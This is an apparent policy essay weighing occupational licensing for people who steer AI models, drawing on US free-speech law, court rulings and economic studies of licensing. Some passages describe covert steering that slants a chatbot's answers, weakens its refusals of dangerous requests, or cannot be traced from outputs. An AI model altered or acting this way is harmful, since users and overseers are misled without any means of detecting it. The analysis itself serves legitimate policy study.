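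The EU's AI Act also covers staff competence, but neither the adopted text nor a later proposal to amend it includes an exam or a licence. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such literacy.

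### Licences and free speech in the United States

American courts are most suspicious of speech restrictions that apply before the speech occurs, which they call prior restraints. A requirement to get a licence before speaking is a standard example. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes this requirement from an outright ban on publishing something, which the government can justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing a paper on steering would face that test and probably fail it.

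A licensing scheme for speech has an easier time if it includes four safeguards:

- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- The authority decides promptly.
- An applicant who is refused can go to court.
- The government has to justify the refusal.

A steering authority that could refuse any applicant "in the public interest", with no deadline for deciding, would fail on the first two counts. Courts do not require the safeguards for a scheme that ignores the content of speech and regulates only its time, place or manner. Mark and Scher add that an existing agency could not safely create such a scheme itself, because courts would expect Congress to authorise it in a new statute.

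This matters only if steering counts as speech, which no Supreme Court decision settles. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a federal rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected speech, but it did not extend that protection to the machine-readable version. The case ended without setting a binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can express ideas but have let the government regulate what the code does.

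Mark and Scher think weights resemble the machine-readable version. Rozenshtein (2024) takes a similar view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues at more length that weights are almost never a person's expression, because no human writes them and hardly anyone can interpret them.

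The opposing arguments are serious. Another article in Lawfare says that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares developers to editors and argues that the Constitution protects their choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Because the law is uncertain, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing regime for weights include free-speech protections whether or not courts require them.

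Steering is hard to place in this debate. Nobody sets a model's eight billion weights individually, but an operator who steers it does choose which trait to push it towards. A newspaper that steers its chatbot towards its own editorial line is doing something close to editing, and Barthold's argument easily covers that. An engineer who steers a model to set out its sums more clearly is not obviously saying anything. Both use the same formula, so a judge would probably have to consider what the operator was trying to achieve.

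If steering is speech, whether a licence is lawful would depend on its conditions. A rule that every operator must log changes and pass a test on side effects applies regardless of what the model outputs, so courts would probably use intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to be substantially related to an important government interest. A ban on steering models towards criticism of the government would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly drawn to serve it. A general ban on "political bias" would also be hard to defend, because an official would have to decide which answers were biased.

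Mark and Scher cite a precedent for a modest scheme. In *Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that sellers of automated trading software register with the commodities regulator. The court was not persuaded that the software was speech. The ruling lends some support to registering commercial operators, though software that tells its user when to buy is very different from a chatbot that discusses elections.

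### What a licence may tell a professional to say

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court made some licensing laws harder to defend. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with penalties of a fine, probation or loss of their licence. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks to clients, objected that the law let her affirm a young client's identity but not help the client change it. The lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of treatment. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, holding that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint.

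The Court rejected Colorado's comparison with traditional medical licensing, partly because licensing laws have usually set qualifications rather than dictated a professional's opinions. According to *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*, Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the reasoning threatens many licensing and malpractice regimes. *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026) agrees that the decision will reach well beyond therapy, and predicts serious problems for a set of little-known licensing statutes.

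*Chiles* may not extend to AI, because an operator is not a therapist and a steered model's answers are not plainly the operator's own words. If courts do extend it, the parts of a steering licence that test competence would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but the parts that control what models may tell the public would be vulnerable. This is a problem for drafters because those vulnerable parts address the more worrying harm. Requiring operators to disclose their steering might be a compromise, though judges can also object to compelled disclosures that go beyond plain facts.

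### The supply-chain ruling against Anthropic

In September 2026 an American court treated a developer's power over its own model as a danger, though in a dispute about military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept its products out of defence work.

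Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one designation unlawful. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" and concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

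Steering would be one of the quicker ways to do what Katsas described. But the ruling is weak support for a licence, because it concerned what a government may refuse to buy, which is a much smaller power than deciding who may work on a model. A licence would not have satisfied the Pentagon either, since its complaint was about Anthropic's intentions, not its engineers' skill.

The two rulings also give a reason for caution about who would hold the power to license. Within a month, one court accepted the government's fear of Anthropic's influence over its model, and another found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. An official who could revoke Anthropic's permission to steer Claude would have had more leverage in that dispute, and Anthropic would have needed the right to a prompt decision and a court hearing.

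## Does licensing make work better or safer?

Licensing laws are based on the prediction that customers will get better or safer work if the state keeps some people out of an occupation. Economists have tested this on midwives, accountants, teachers, home repairers and Uber drivers, among others. Nobody can yet test it on people who steer AI models, because no licence for them exists. Results from other occupations are useful here only where the reasons for those results would also apply to steering.

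### How a minimum standard can help or hurt

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad sellers can drive out good ones. Buyers of used cars cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon", so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality, and buyers then offer even less. Hayne Leland applied the idea to professions in 1979. In such a market a minimum standard can leave people better off overall, though Leland warned that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high.

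Suppose a town has twenty households with faulty boilers and twenty repairers, ten good and ten bad. A good repair is worth £100 to a household and a bad one £20. In the time a repair takes, a good repairer could earn £70 doing something else, and a bad one £10. The households know all this but can't tell which repairers are good.

If all twenty repairers offered their services, the average repair would be worth £60. The good repairers would refuse to work for that, because they can earn £70 elsewhere. Once they have gone, households will pay at most £20. Each bad repair is worth £20 and the repairer gives up £10 to do it, so it creates £10 of value. The ten bad repairs therefore create £100 in all, and the price affects only how households and repairers divide it.

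Now the council requires a licence. Only the good repairers can pass the exam, which costs them £10 per job. Each good repair creates £100 − £70 − £10 = £20, and the total rises to £200.

The licence does harm if good repairers can earn only £50 elsewhere instead of £70. Without a licence, they would work for, say, £55, which households would pay for an average repair, and all twenty repairers would work. The good repairs would create £50 each and the bad ones £10 each, for a total of £600. With the licence, the ten good repairers create £40 each, for a total of £400, and ten households go without a repair they would have been glad to have.

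A voluntary certificate works better than the licence in both cases, as long as households understand and trust it. Good repairers take the exam and can charge more, while a household that wants a cheap £20 repair can still buy one. The licence works better when a bad repair harms someone other than the household or the repairer. The last line of the table shows the original market if each bad repair also does £30 of damage to the flat next door.

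| What changes | No rule | Certificate | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £100 | £300 | £200 |
| Good repairers could earn £50 elsewhere | £600 | £500 | £400 |
| Each bad repair costs a neighbour £30 | −£200 | £0 | £200 |

Unlike the boiler repairers, whose skill is fixed, real workers can become more skilled. Carl Shapiro argued in 1986 that a training requirement can raise quality because trained people find it easier to do good work. Customers who care about quality gain, while those who would have settled for cheap, basic work lose.

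An early draft of Hall, Hicks and colleagues' *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* reviews several ways licensing could lower quality rather than raise it. Higher prices may lead people, especially those with low incomes, to do the job themselves or go without. Workers protected from competition by a licence may also make less effort. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether a given licence will help.

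### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from American midwives a century ago. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to hold a licence. At the start of the period, most women gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so the mother's survival depended unusually directly on the attendant's skill. Midwifery had been wholly unregulated before the laws, so the study compares licensing with no licensing.

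The researchers compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a licence with the change over the same years in states that did not have one. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(M) = β × L + state effect + year effect + other factors

where M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if the state required a licence and 0 if it did not. The state effect takes care of lasting differences, such as those between Mississippi and Wisconsin. The year effect takes care of national changes, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The other factors in the fuller versions included the number of doctors, the rules for licensing doctors, women's right to vote, and stand-ins for the quality of milk and water.

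In the simplest version, β was −0.076, which means deaths were about 7.3% lower with a licence (e^(−0.076) ≈ 0.927). The average death rate over the period was 648 per 100,000 births, and a version that estimated the change in this rate directly gave a reduction of about 44 per 100,000. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War. If all the lives saved were their own patients', deaths among those patients fell by about 18% (7.3 ÷ 0.40).

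Adding other factors barely changed the estimate. Data from 539 towns and cities gave a much larger reduction of 19% to 22%, but this fell to 6.7% when the researchers adjusted for each city's existing trend, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. The state results are sounder because they barely changed under the same adjustment.

Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not detectably fall in states with licences, as they should have if those states were simply becoming cleaner. Maternal deaths also did not start to fall before the laws came in. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid a death from childbed fever, an infection of the womb, by recording a different illness on the death certificate. Anderson and colleagues checked the illnesses used for this and found no increase in deaths recorded under them where midwives needed a licence.

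Deaths from childbed fever fell by about 8% and deaths from other complications by about 7%. The simple training behind these declines taught midwives to keep clean, interfere as little as possible, and call a doctor when they saw danger signs. Wisconsin set an exam of twelve questions, including one on the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy. Mississippi set no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases.

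In states with the lightest requirements, where basic instruction from a nurse or health officer could be enough, deaths still fell by about 5%. States that required an exam did no better. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school seemed to do better, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The reduction was clearest in towns, where by many accounts officials enforced the law more strictly, and in the countryside it was too small to distinguish from chance.

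Licensing does not seem to have left mothers without trained help. The number of women who told the census they were midwives did not fall, though the census missed many untrained neighbours and relatives who attended births. The benefits were concentrated in states with larger Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives.

### Later studies in health care

Modern studies of health workers have found much smaller effects. Kiser (2024) examined American births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, mostly among women with low-risk pregnancies, and Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. In this case the licence widened people's choice of midwife, at a time when hospitals could treat most emergencies.

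Anderson and colleagues also summarise studies of stricter rules for professions that already had licences. Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work appeared to cost more in those states. Requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor made no difference to birth weight or to injuries during birth, but led to more caesareans. Preventing nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs had no relation to infant deaths.

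A study of doctors' licences in the early twentieth century had more favourable results. States with tougher requirements had fewer deaths from childbirth and from appendicitis. The childbirth result comes from only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, so something else may explain it. The appendicitis result is a little more convincing, because the disease occurs more or less at random and the outcome depends heavily on the treatment.

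### Accountants and teachers

American accountants once needed 120 credit hours of university study, or about four years, to become certified public accountants (this certification is a licence in the sense used here). States raised the requirement to 150 hours at different times, and the extra hours could often be in any subject. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) uses these differences in timing to compare accountants who qualified under the new rule with those who had not had to meet it.

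Requiring accountants to complete an additional year of study reduced the number of people entering the profession, and it put off strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under the rule did no better on career measures of quality. They left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well. Careers and writing samples are only indirect evidence of whether someone audits accounts competently, and an employer might miss a rare but serious mistake. Still, if the extra year had made people much better at the job, some difference ought to have appeared. Accountants in some places can now qualify by substituting experience for some of the study, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*.

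The evidence on teachers is more mixed. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Larsen, Ju, Kapor and Yu (2020) studied American states that tightened or loosened their licensing requirements for teachers between 1991 and 2007. They judged teachers by how selective their universities had been. Stricter requirements, particularly for academic coursework, led to fewer secondary school teachers from the least selective universities, and schools in poor districts were not noticeably worse off.

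Pupils' results matter more than the selectivity of a teacher's university, which doesn't guarantee good teaching. In an earlier 2015 paper, Larsen found that test scores rose with stricter requirements, but mainly in the upper half of the distribution and in richer districts. This fits Shapiro's argument that the people who gain from higher standards are those who would have paid for quality anyway.

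### Home services and Uber drivers

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) studied a large website on which people hire painters, interior designers and other home-service workers. The website displayed a worker's licence once it had checked it, and the delay varied, so the researchers could see whether the same worker won more jobs after the licence appeared. Displaying the licence made hardly any difference compared with price and customer reviews. States and trades with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the site again.

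The Institute for Justice, an American law firm that campaigns against licensing, compared ratings on the review site Yelp for businesses close to either side of state borders. It made nine comparisons across six occupations, including locksmiths, tree trimmers and barbers. Seven showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists in New York had better ratings than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the licensing requirements were heavier. Comparing businesses near a border is sensible, but Yelp reviews are a poor measure of a locksmith's work because customers may never find out how easily a burglar could open the new lock.

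Uber drivers are easier to compare because the app records how they drive. Uber also assigns each trip to the nearest driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed driver is largely a matter of chance. The final version of *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers on customers' star ratings and on sudden braking and acceleration, as recorded by the drivers' phones.

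Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing ride-hailing drivers improved the service in Houston or New Jersey. Houston required drivers to pass a fingerprint check and obtain a licence until May 2017, when a Texas law overrode the city's rules. The drivers who entered the market after the change were much less experienced than those already there, but the two groups' ratings and driving were indistinguishable. In New Jersey, drivers licensed in New York City could pick up passengers alongside local drivers without that licence, which required several courses, including one in defensive driving, and cost at least $2,000.

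CLEAR (2026), a US Labor Department service that grades employment research, reviewed an earlier version of this work from Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation. In Houston, where the sample had about 83,000 trips with licensed drivers and 81,000 with unlicensed ones, passengers rated the licensed drivers higher, but those drivers braked hard more often. In New Jersey, where the sample had about 481,000 trips with licensed drivers and 983,000 with unlicensed ones, the licensed drivers got lower ratings but braked hard less often.

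CLEAR rated the causal evidence in both places as low because the two groups of drivers differed in ways the analysis could not fully account for. The 2026 version adds statistical methods, and its more cautious conclusion of "no consistent evidence" seems right. Uber supplied the data, and Hall worked there at the time of the early draft, although his co-authors Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company.

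*How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study by Susan Athey and colleagues that compared unlicensed UberX drivers in Chicago with licensed taxi drivers booked through the same app. The UberX drivers did better on speeding, sudden braking and acceleration, while the taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. Uber warned UberX drivers about poor ratings and could remove them from the app, but it did not do this to the taxi drivers. Continuous monitoring may have worked as well as initial screening, or better, though the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

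### Why the results differ

The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of licensing and quality. The institute labels 5 results positive, 3 negative, 12 no effect and 9 mixed. Three of the five positive results concern estate agents, and the other two concern teachers in New York City and the midwives. The totals are only a rough guide, because the institute is an advocacy group that chose and labelled the studies itself, and the studies vary a lot in quality.

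The table is more useful for showing what the studies measured. Only four of them counted deaths. The others used measures such as test scores, customer complaints, online reviews and insurance premiums. The one study of airline pilots measured flight delays, although the law it evaluated was meant to make flying safer. Researchers still rely on reviews. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026), for example, links licensing records to ratings data for 38 occupations.

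Ratings are a crude measure even of ordinary quality. Hall and colleagues' early draft reports that nearly 86% of rated Uber trips in the United States between 2012 and early 2017 received five stars, and fewer than 2% received one star. With so many top marks, ratings could easily fail to show a real difference between two groups of drivers. They also miss the problems customers don't notice, which a licence is supposed to prevent.

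Rare disasters are harder still to study. Suppose unlicensed workers cause a disaster in a fraction p of jobs and a licence would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a study needs about

n = 7.84 × (p + p/2) ÷ (p/2)² ≈ 47 ÷ p

jobs in each group. At the maternal death rate of the early twentieth century, when p was about 0.0065, that is roughly 7,300 births. For a disaster that happens once in a million jobs, it is 47 million, nearly a hundred times the number of licensed trips in the New Jersey comparison. Even a study of electricians' own deaths and injuries from 1992 to 2007 was inconclusive, as the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, reports. When a study finds no effect on safety, the reason may be that it was too small to find one.

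The studies also differ in what they compare. Researchers studying accountants, teachers, dentists and nurses mostly compared stricter requirements with looser ones, so their results offer little evidence about what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. Midwifery is the clearest example of a first licence in a trade that had no rules. The Uber studies compare people with and without a licence, but every driver already held an ordinary driving licence and had to satisfy the company's own system, so the Houston licence was a second or third layer of protection.

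Licensing requirements also differ in how closely they match the danger. The midwives' training dealt with dirty hands, which caused childbed fever. It is much less clear what harm the accountants' fifth year of university was meant to prevent.

The most recent general survey is Janna Johnson's "Occupational Licensing in the United States", in the Winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Miron (2026), who wants fewer licences, links to it in *Freeing Workers to Work* when arguing that the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, recommends the survey as a starting point and takes the milder view that some licences surely make sense but licensing involves real trade-offs.

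A 2015 US government review also concluded that licensing can improve quality and safety if governments design it carefully. But only 2 of the 12 studies it examined found better quality under stricter licensing, and the review reported that many licensing boards do little to monitor the people they license. The evidence that licensing improves work is weak for most occupations, and it is also thin for the most dangerous kinds of work.

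### Could an exam teach people to steer safely?

Licensing helped midwives partly because they could be taught useful advice that was short and correct and did not go out of date.

A competent engineer could probably learn in a few days to run the tests that would have caught the tutoring company's mistake. Other parts of steering, such as predicting side effects, are still unsettled, and an exam on them would soon be out of date.

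The experience of midwives and accountants suggests that a short course would work better than a long qualification. An authority could also require the tests themselves without specifying who carries them out. By 1913, North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands, more than twenty years before it required a licence. Such a rule is probably easier to apply to software than to home births, because a company can keep a record of every test it runs.

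### Can customers see the harm?

A standard helps in the boiler market because households can't recognise a bad repair. Users can recognise some bad steering, such as when a chatbot rambles or repeats itself, and they will complain and the company will look for another supplier. But they get no such warning when a chatbot recommends one make of van slightly too often or refuses dangerous requests slightly less reliably. Camargo proved that no one can identify the cause of a slant from outputs alone, which makes such steering an extreme case of hidden quality.

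Something like Akerlof's problem could therefore arise among companies that host models. Careful testing costs money, and if customers cannot see the benefit, a careless host can charge less and win their business. No study has measured whether this is happening. Many of a host's customers are companies, which can read an audit report or ask for a certificate, and in the simplest version of the boiler market a certificate created more value than a licence.

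The same secrecy makes a licence harder to enforce. When a midwife's patient died, there was a body, a death certificate (though sometimes a false one) and usually only one attendant to question. A person who reads a slightly slanted answer has nothing to report, and the developer, the host or the customer company might have caused the slant. A licensing board that waited for complaints would therefore rarely receive any about the worst kind of steering.

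### Who bears the harm?

Harm to outsiders is the best theoretical reason to prefer a licence to a certificate, and steering can cause it. A host may have a contract with a tutoring company, but if steering introduces errors, the pupils learn the wrong sums. If an advertiser pays for a slanted assistant, both the host and the advertiser are satisfied, so neither has reason to seek a certificate of honesty. Steering can also harm people who may never have used the model, such as fraud victims and misled voters. This matches the last row of the boiler table, in which only the licence created any value.

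Midwives who infected their patients did so out of ignorance, which training could cure, but a host that sells a hidden slant does so on purpose. The threat of losing a licence might deter the host, but only if the board had a realistic chance of finding out, and the 2015 review suggests that many boards do not look very hard. For deliberate abuse, the continuous monitoring of Uber drivers is probably a better model than the midwives' exam.

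## What does licensing cost, and who ends up controlling it?

Even if a licence made steering safer, somebody would have to pay for it. According to R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), the average American licence requires 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees. The fees are small compared with a year of lost earnings. Society also loses the work that people would have done if the licence had not kept them out, though nobody is billed for it.

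### How Kleiner and Soltas put a price on a licence

American states often differ in which jobs they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and 21 of the 50 states license the opticians who fit glasses. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) treats these differences as more or less accidental and uses them to estimate the effects of licensing.

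They took survey answers from about 625,000 workers in 483 occupations between 2015 and 2018, and worked out what share of each occupation held a government licence in each state. In simplified form, they then estimated

y = β × (share licensed) + occupation effect + state effect + other factors

where y is an outcome such as the logarithm of hourly pay. The occupation effect allows for electricians earning more than opticians everywhere, and the state effect allows for some states paying everyone more. β is then the change when an occupation goes from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed.

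Pay rose by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but the number of people employed fell by 29%. Licensing also delayed entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years, and the number of workers aged 25 or under fell by 48%.

Kleiner and Soltas calculate that the 15% pay rise covers only about 60% of the cost of the training, so workers lose overall. If the extra pay made up for that cost, people would be as keen to enter the occupation as before, but they are less keen.

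The effect on customers is harder to measure, since nobody records what a better-trained optician is worth to them. Kleiner and Soltas infer it from spending. The figures above imply that the total paid to the occupation is multiplied by roughly

1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71 ≈ 0.84

which is a fall of about 16%. In their model, customers spend less on an occupation when its price rises by more than the extra quality is worth to them. Customers do value licensed work more, by enough to offset 80% of the higher price. If the price goes up by 15%, about 12 points of the increase buy something customers want and the other 3 are a loss.

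One formula combines the two responses:

Δ ln W = (1/σ) × Δ ln s + [(1 + η) / (η(ε − 1))] × Δ ln(wH)

W is the surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation, s is the share of all workers who are in it, and wH is its total pay. The other letters describe how people respond to prices. σ is larger if workers change occupation readily, ε is larger if customers switch readily to other services, and η is larger if people work few extra hours when pay rises. Kleiner and Soltas took σ and ε from earlier research, and report that other plausible values lead to the same conclusion. They estimate that a licence destroys about 12% of the surplus, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and customers 30%.

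That figure applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value a licence more in occupations where licences are common. They extend that trend to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, and conclude that licensing probably does more good than harm there. Their method relies on the differences between states being accidental, but they admit that they don't fully understand why states license different occupations.

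A bigger problem with applying the 12% figure to steering is that the model includes only benefits customers would pay for and assumes that nobody else is harmed. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of passers-by at a building site, whose safety the client may not pay for. The main argument for a steering licence is that it would protect people in that position, such as voters misled by a slanted chatbot. The estimated losses of workers and time don't depend on this assumption, though, and a 1.1-year delay is long in a field where researchers keep overturning standard methods.

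### Fewer workers, who move less

Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the number of workers in it by 17% to 27%. They compared counties on either side of state borders, where local economies should be similar but licensing laws may differ. For each county, they divided the share of workers in an occupation by the share who were schoolteachers, then tested whether this ratio was lower where the occupation needed a licence, after allowing for pay.

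This is a useful check on the 29%, partly because Morris Kleiner is an author of most of the other research on costs described here. But the border counties lay in fewer than twenty states, and an electrician who moves ten miles to avoid a licence counts twice, as a loss on one side of the border and a gain on the other.

Licences also discourage people from moving between states, because they may have to qualify again. *Occupational Licensing Reduces Interstate Mobility* (Center for Jobs, 2026) describes a study of this by Janna Johnson and Kleiner, who used census survey data on migration. An early draft of the study found that people in occupations with state-specific exams moved between states 36% less than others. The version published in 2020 revised this to about 7%. Neither version found a reduction in moves among people in occupations with a national exam.

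Some states now recognise licences from elsewhere, though often with conditions. Some accept only licences with requirements "substantially similar" to their own, and Arizona recognises outside licences only for people who already live there (Reason, 2025).

Someone who steers models can work from anywhere, so where their customers are matters more than where they live. A dentist who treats patients in one town needs one licence, but if every American state licensed steering for its own residents, a host with customers across the country would need fifty. If each licence cost a hypothetical $5,000 a year, the total would be $250,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford but a five-person firm could not. A single national licence would solve this within the United States, but a firm that sells abroad could still need licences from other countries.

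### Licensing in 44 countries

Most research on licensing is American, but *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compares 44 countries, using new surveys in places such as India, Mexico and South Africa. The share of workers with a licence ranges from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India, and is about 25% in a typical country. Licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than similar workers without a licence.

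Countries with more licensing tend to be poorer and more corrupt, and to have more people working outside tax and labour law. In an article for the website ProMarket, Hartley and Kleiner take this as a sign that licences mostly protect insiders. They argue that if licensing mainly protected consumers, well-governed countries would have more of it. But Germany, Australia and Israel license heavily and are rich and well governed, which Hartley and Kleiner attribute to long-established apprenticeship and training systems.

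They are more careful in their research summary, where they allow that poor countries may adopt licences to fix bad work, or that some deeper feature of a country's institutions may explain both the licensing and the poverty. The surveys also rely on self-reports and mostly miss informal workers, which is a serious gap in a country like India. Conversable Economist is wary of the comparisons for that reason. The international evidence shows that licensing is common almost everywhere, but it can't show whether licences make countries poorer.

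### When a licence helps people get in

A licence can also help workers whom employers would otherwise doubt. Many American employers avoid hiring people with criminal records, and "ban-the-box" laws in some states stop them asking about records on application forms. Employers who can't ask may guess, and may be more likely to assume that a Black man has a record than that a white man does. If a licence excludes people with serious convictions, employers can infer that a licensed applicant has none and don't need to guess.

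Blair and Chung (2025), in *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, find the pattern this predicts. Black men gained the most pay from a licence in occupations that barred felons, particularly in ban-the-box states and at small businesses. Their earlier border study also fits, since it found that licensing reduced the number of white workers more than the number of Black workers. But barring felons also excludes people with felony convictions who would do the job well.

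A licence works as a signal only if it is hard enough to get. *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) places the best cost between zero, where the licence screens out nobody, and infinity, where it screens out everybody.

An official credential in steering might similarly help a self-taught engineer in Nairobi who has never worked for a famous company. But a voluntary certificate could send the same signal if employers trusted the exam, and it would not bar engineers who couldn't afford the exam from steering models.

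### Why a profession may want a strict licence

Economists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. This doesn't require bribery or bad faith. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, model a politician who cares about both public welfare and the support of organised groups. Suppose the politician is considering a little more compulsory training. If fees are small, the gain to a professional association's members is

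r − c_m

and the gain to society is proportional to

r − c_a

where r is the resulting rise in pay, c_m is what the training costs the members, and c_a is what it costs the average worker in the occupation. What customers think the training is worth is already part of r, because it affects what they will pay.

An authority could add a month of training for people who steer models. If customers value it at 2% of the price and it costs the average worker 4% of earnings, pay rises by about 3%, halfway between the two, assuming workers and customers respond equally strongly to prices. Society loses, because the average worker's pay rises by less than the training costs (3 − 4 = −1). But staff at a large developer take the course at work, so it costs them only 1% and they gain 2% (3 − 1 = 2). They could sincerely believe the training is useful while also profiting from it. Even if customers thought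 it was worthless, pay would rise by 2% and the developer's staff would gain 1%.

The model also allows for the opposite mistake. If training costs an association's members more than it costs others, they will lobby for too little of it. Carollo and colleagues think this is less common, because association members tend to be more able than average and new laws are usually more lenient towards people already in the job.

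### From the first request to the exam

Carollo and colleagues tested these ideas on the history of more than 250 American occupations from 1870 to 2020. For nine of them, including doctors, nurses and accountants, they dated the founding of each state's professional association. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation had risen by about 20 percentage points, with no sign of an increase beforehand. In 1906 the Maryland nurses' association reported that 12 of 21 state societies had won registration laws and that the others were "nothing daunted". Civil engineers were an exception. The founding of their state associations made no difference, and their national society at first opposed licensing.

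Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated than others of the same size. Carollo and colleagues found this by predicting how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state before 1940, based on where earlier migrants from the same countries had settled and what work they did elsewhere. Many early laws required practitioners to be American citizens or speak English, requirements that have little to do with the ability to do work such as auditing accounts.

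Once a legislature agrees to a licence, it has to decide what to do about people already doing the work. Most laws exempt them from at least some of the requirements, a practice known as grandfathering. This is often fair, as an experienced nurse shouldn't have to stop work to prove they can do the job. But it also lets existing workers lobby for a strict exam that they may not have to take themselves, and it allows the least competent of them to keep working.

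The legislature usually leaves the details of licensing to a board and fills most of the seats with practitioners because they understand the work. The board or a professional body writes the exam and sets the pass mark. Carollo and colleagues cite some historical evidence that boards used pass rates to limit numbers without an official quota.

Control of training can have the same effect. According to figures quoted by Conversable Economist, the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34%. In 2025 each place had 2.3 applicants. Doctors also come from osteopathic schools and from abroad, so the shortage of places overstates the shortage of doctors. Even so, America has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

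States have permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the occupational regulations in Carollo and colleagues' data, and many of those covered trades that had almost vanished, such as shoeing horses. More than half of the certification and registration laws eventually became licences. A register of people who steer models might therefore become a licence later. However, among laws passed since 1980, an existing register no longer made a licence significantly more likely.

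### The dentists and the tooth whiteners

The best-known American case on a board protecting its own profession is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, one was a hygienist, and one represented the public.

Dentists in the state earned good money from whitening teeth. When beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began offering it for less, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and they stopped.

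The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the board of illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that it was part of the state, and states are largely immune from that law. The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the same market.

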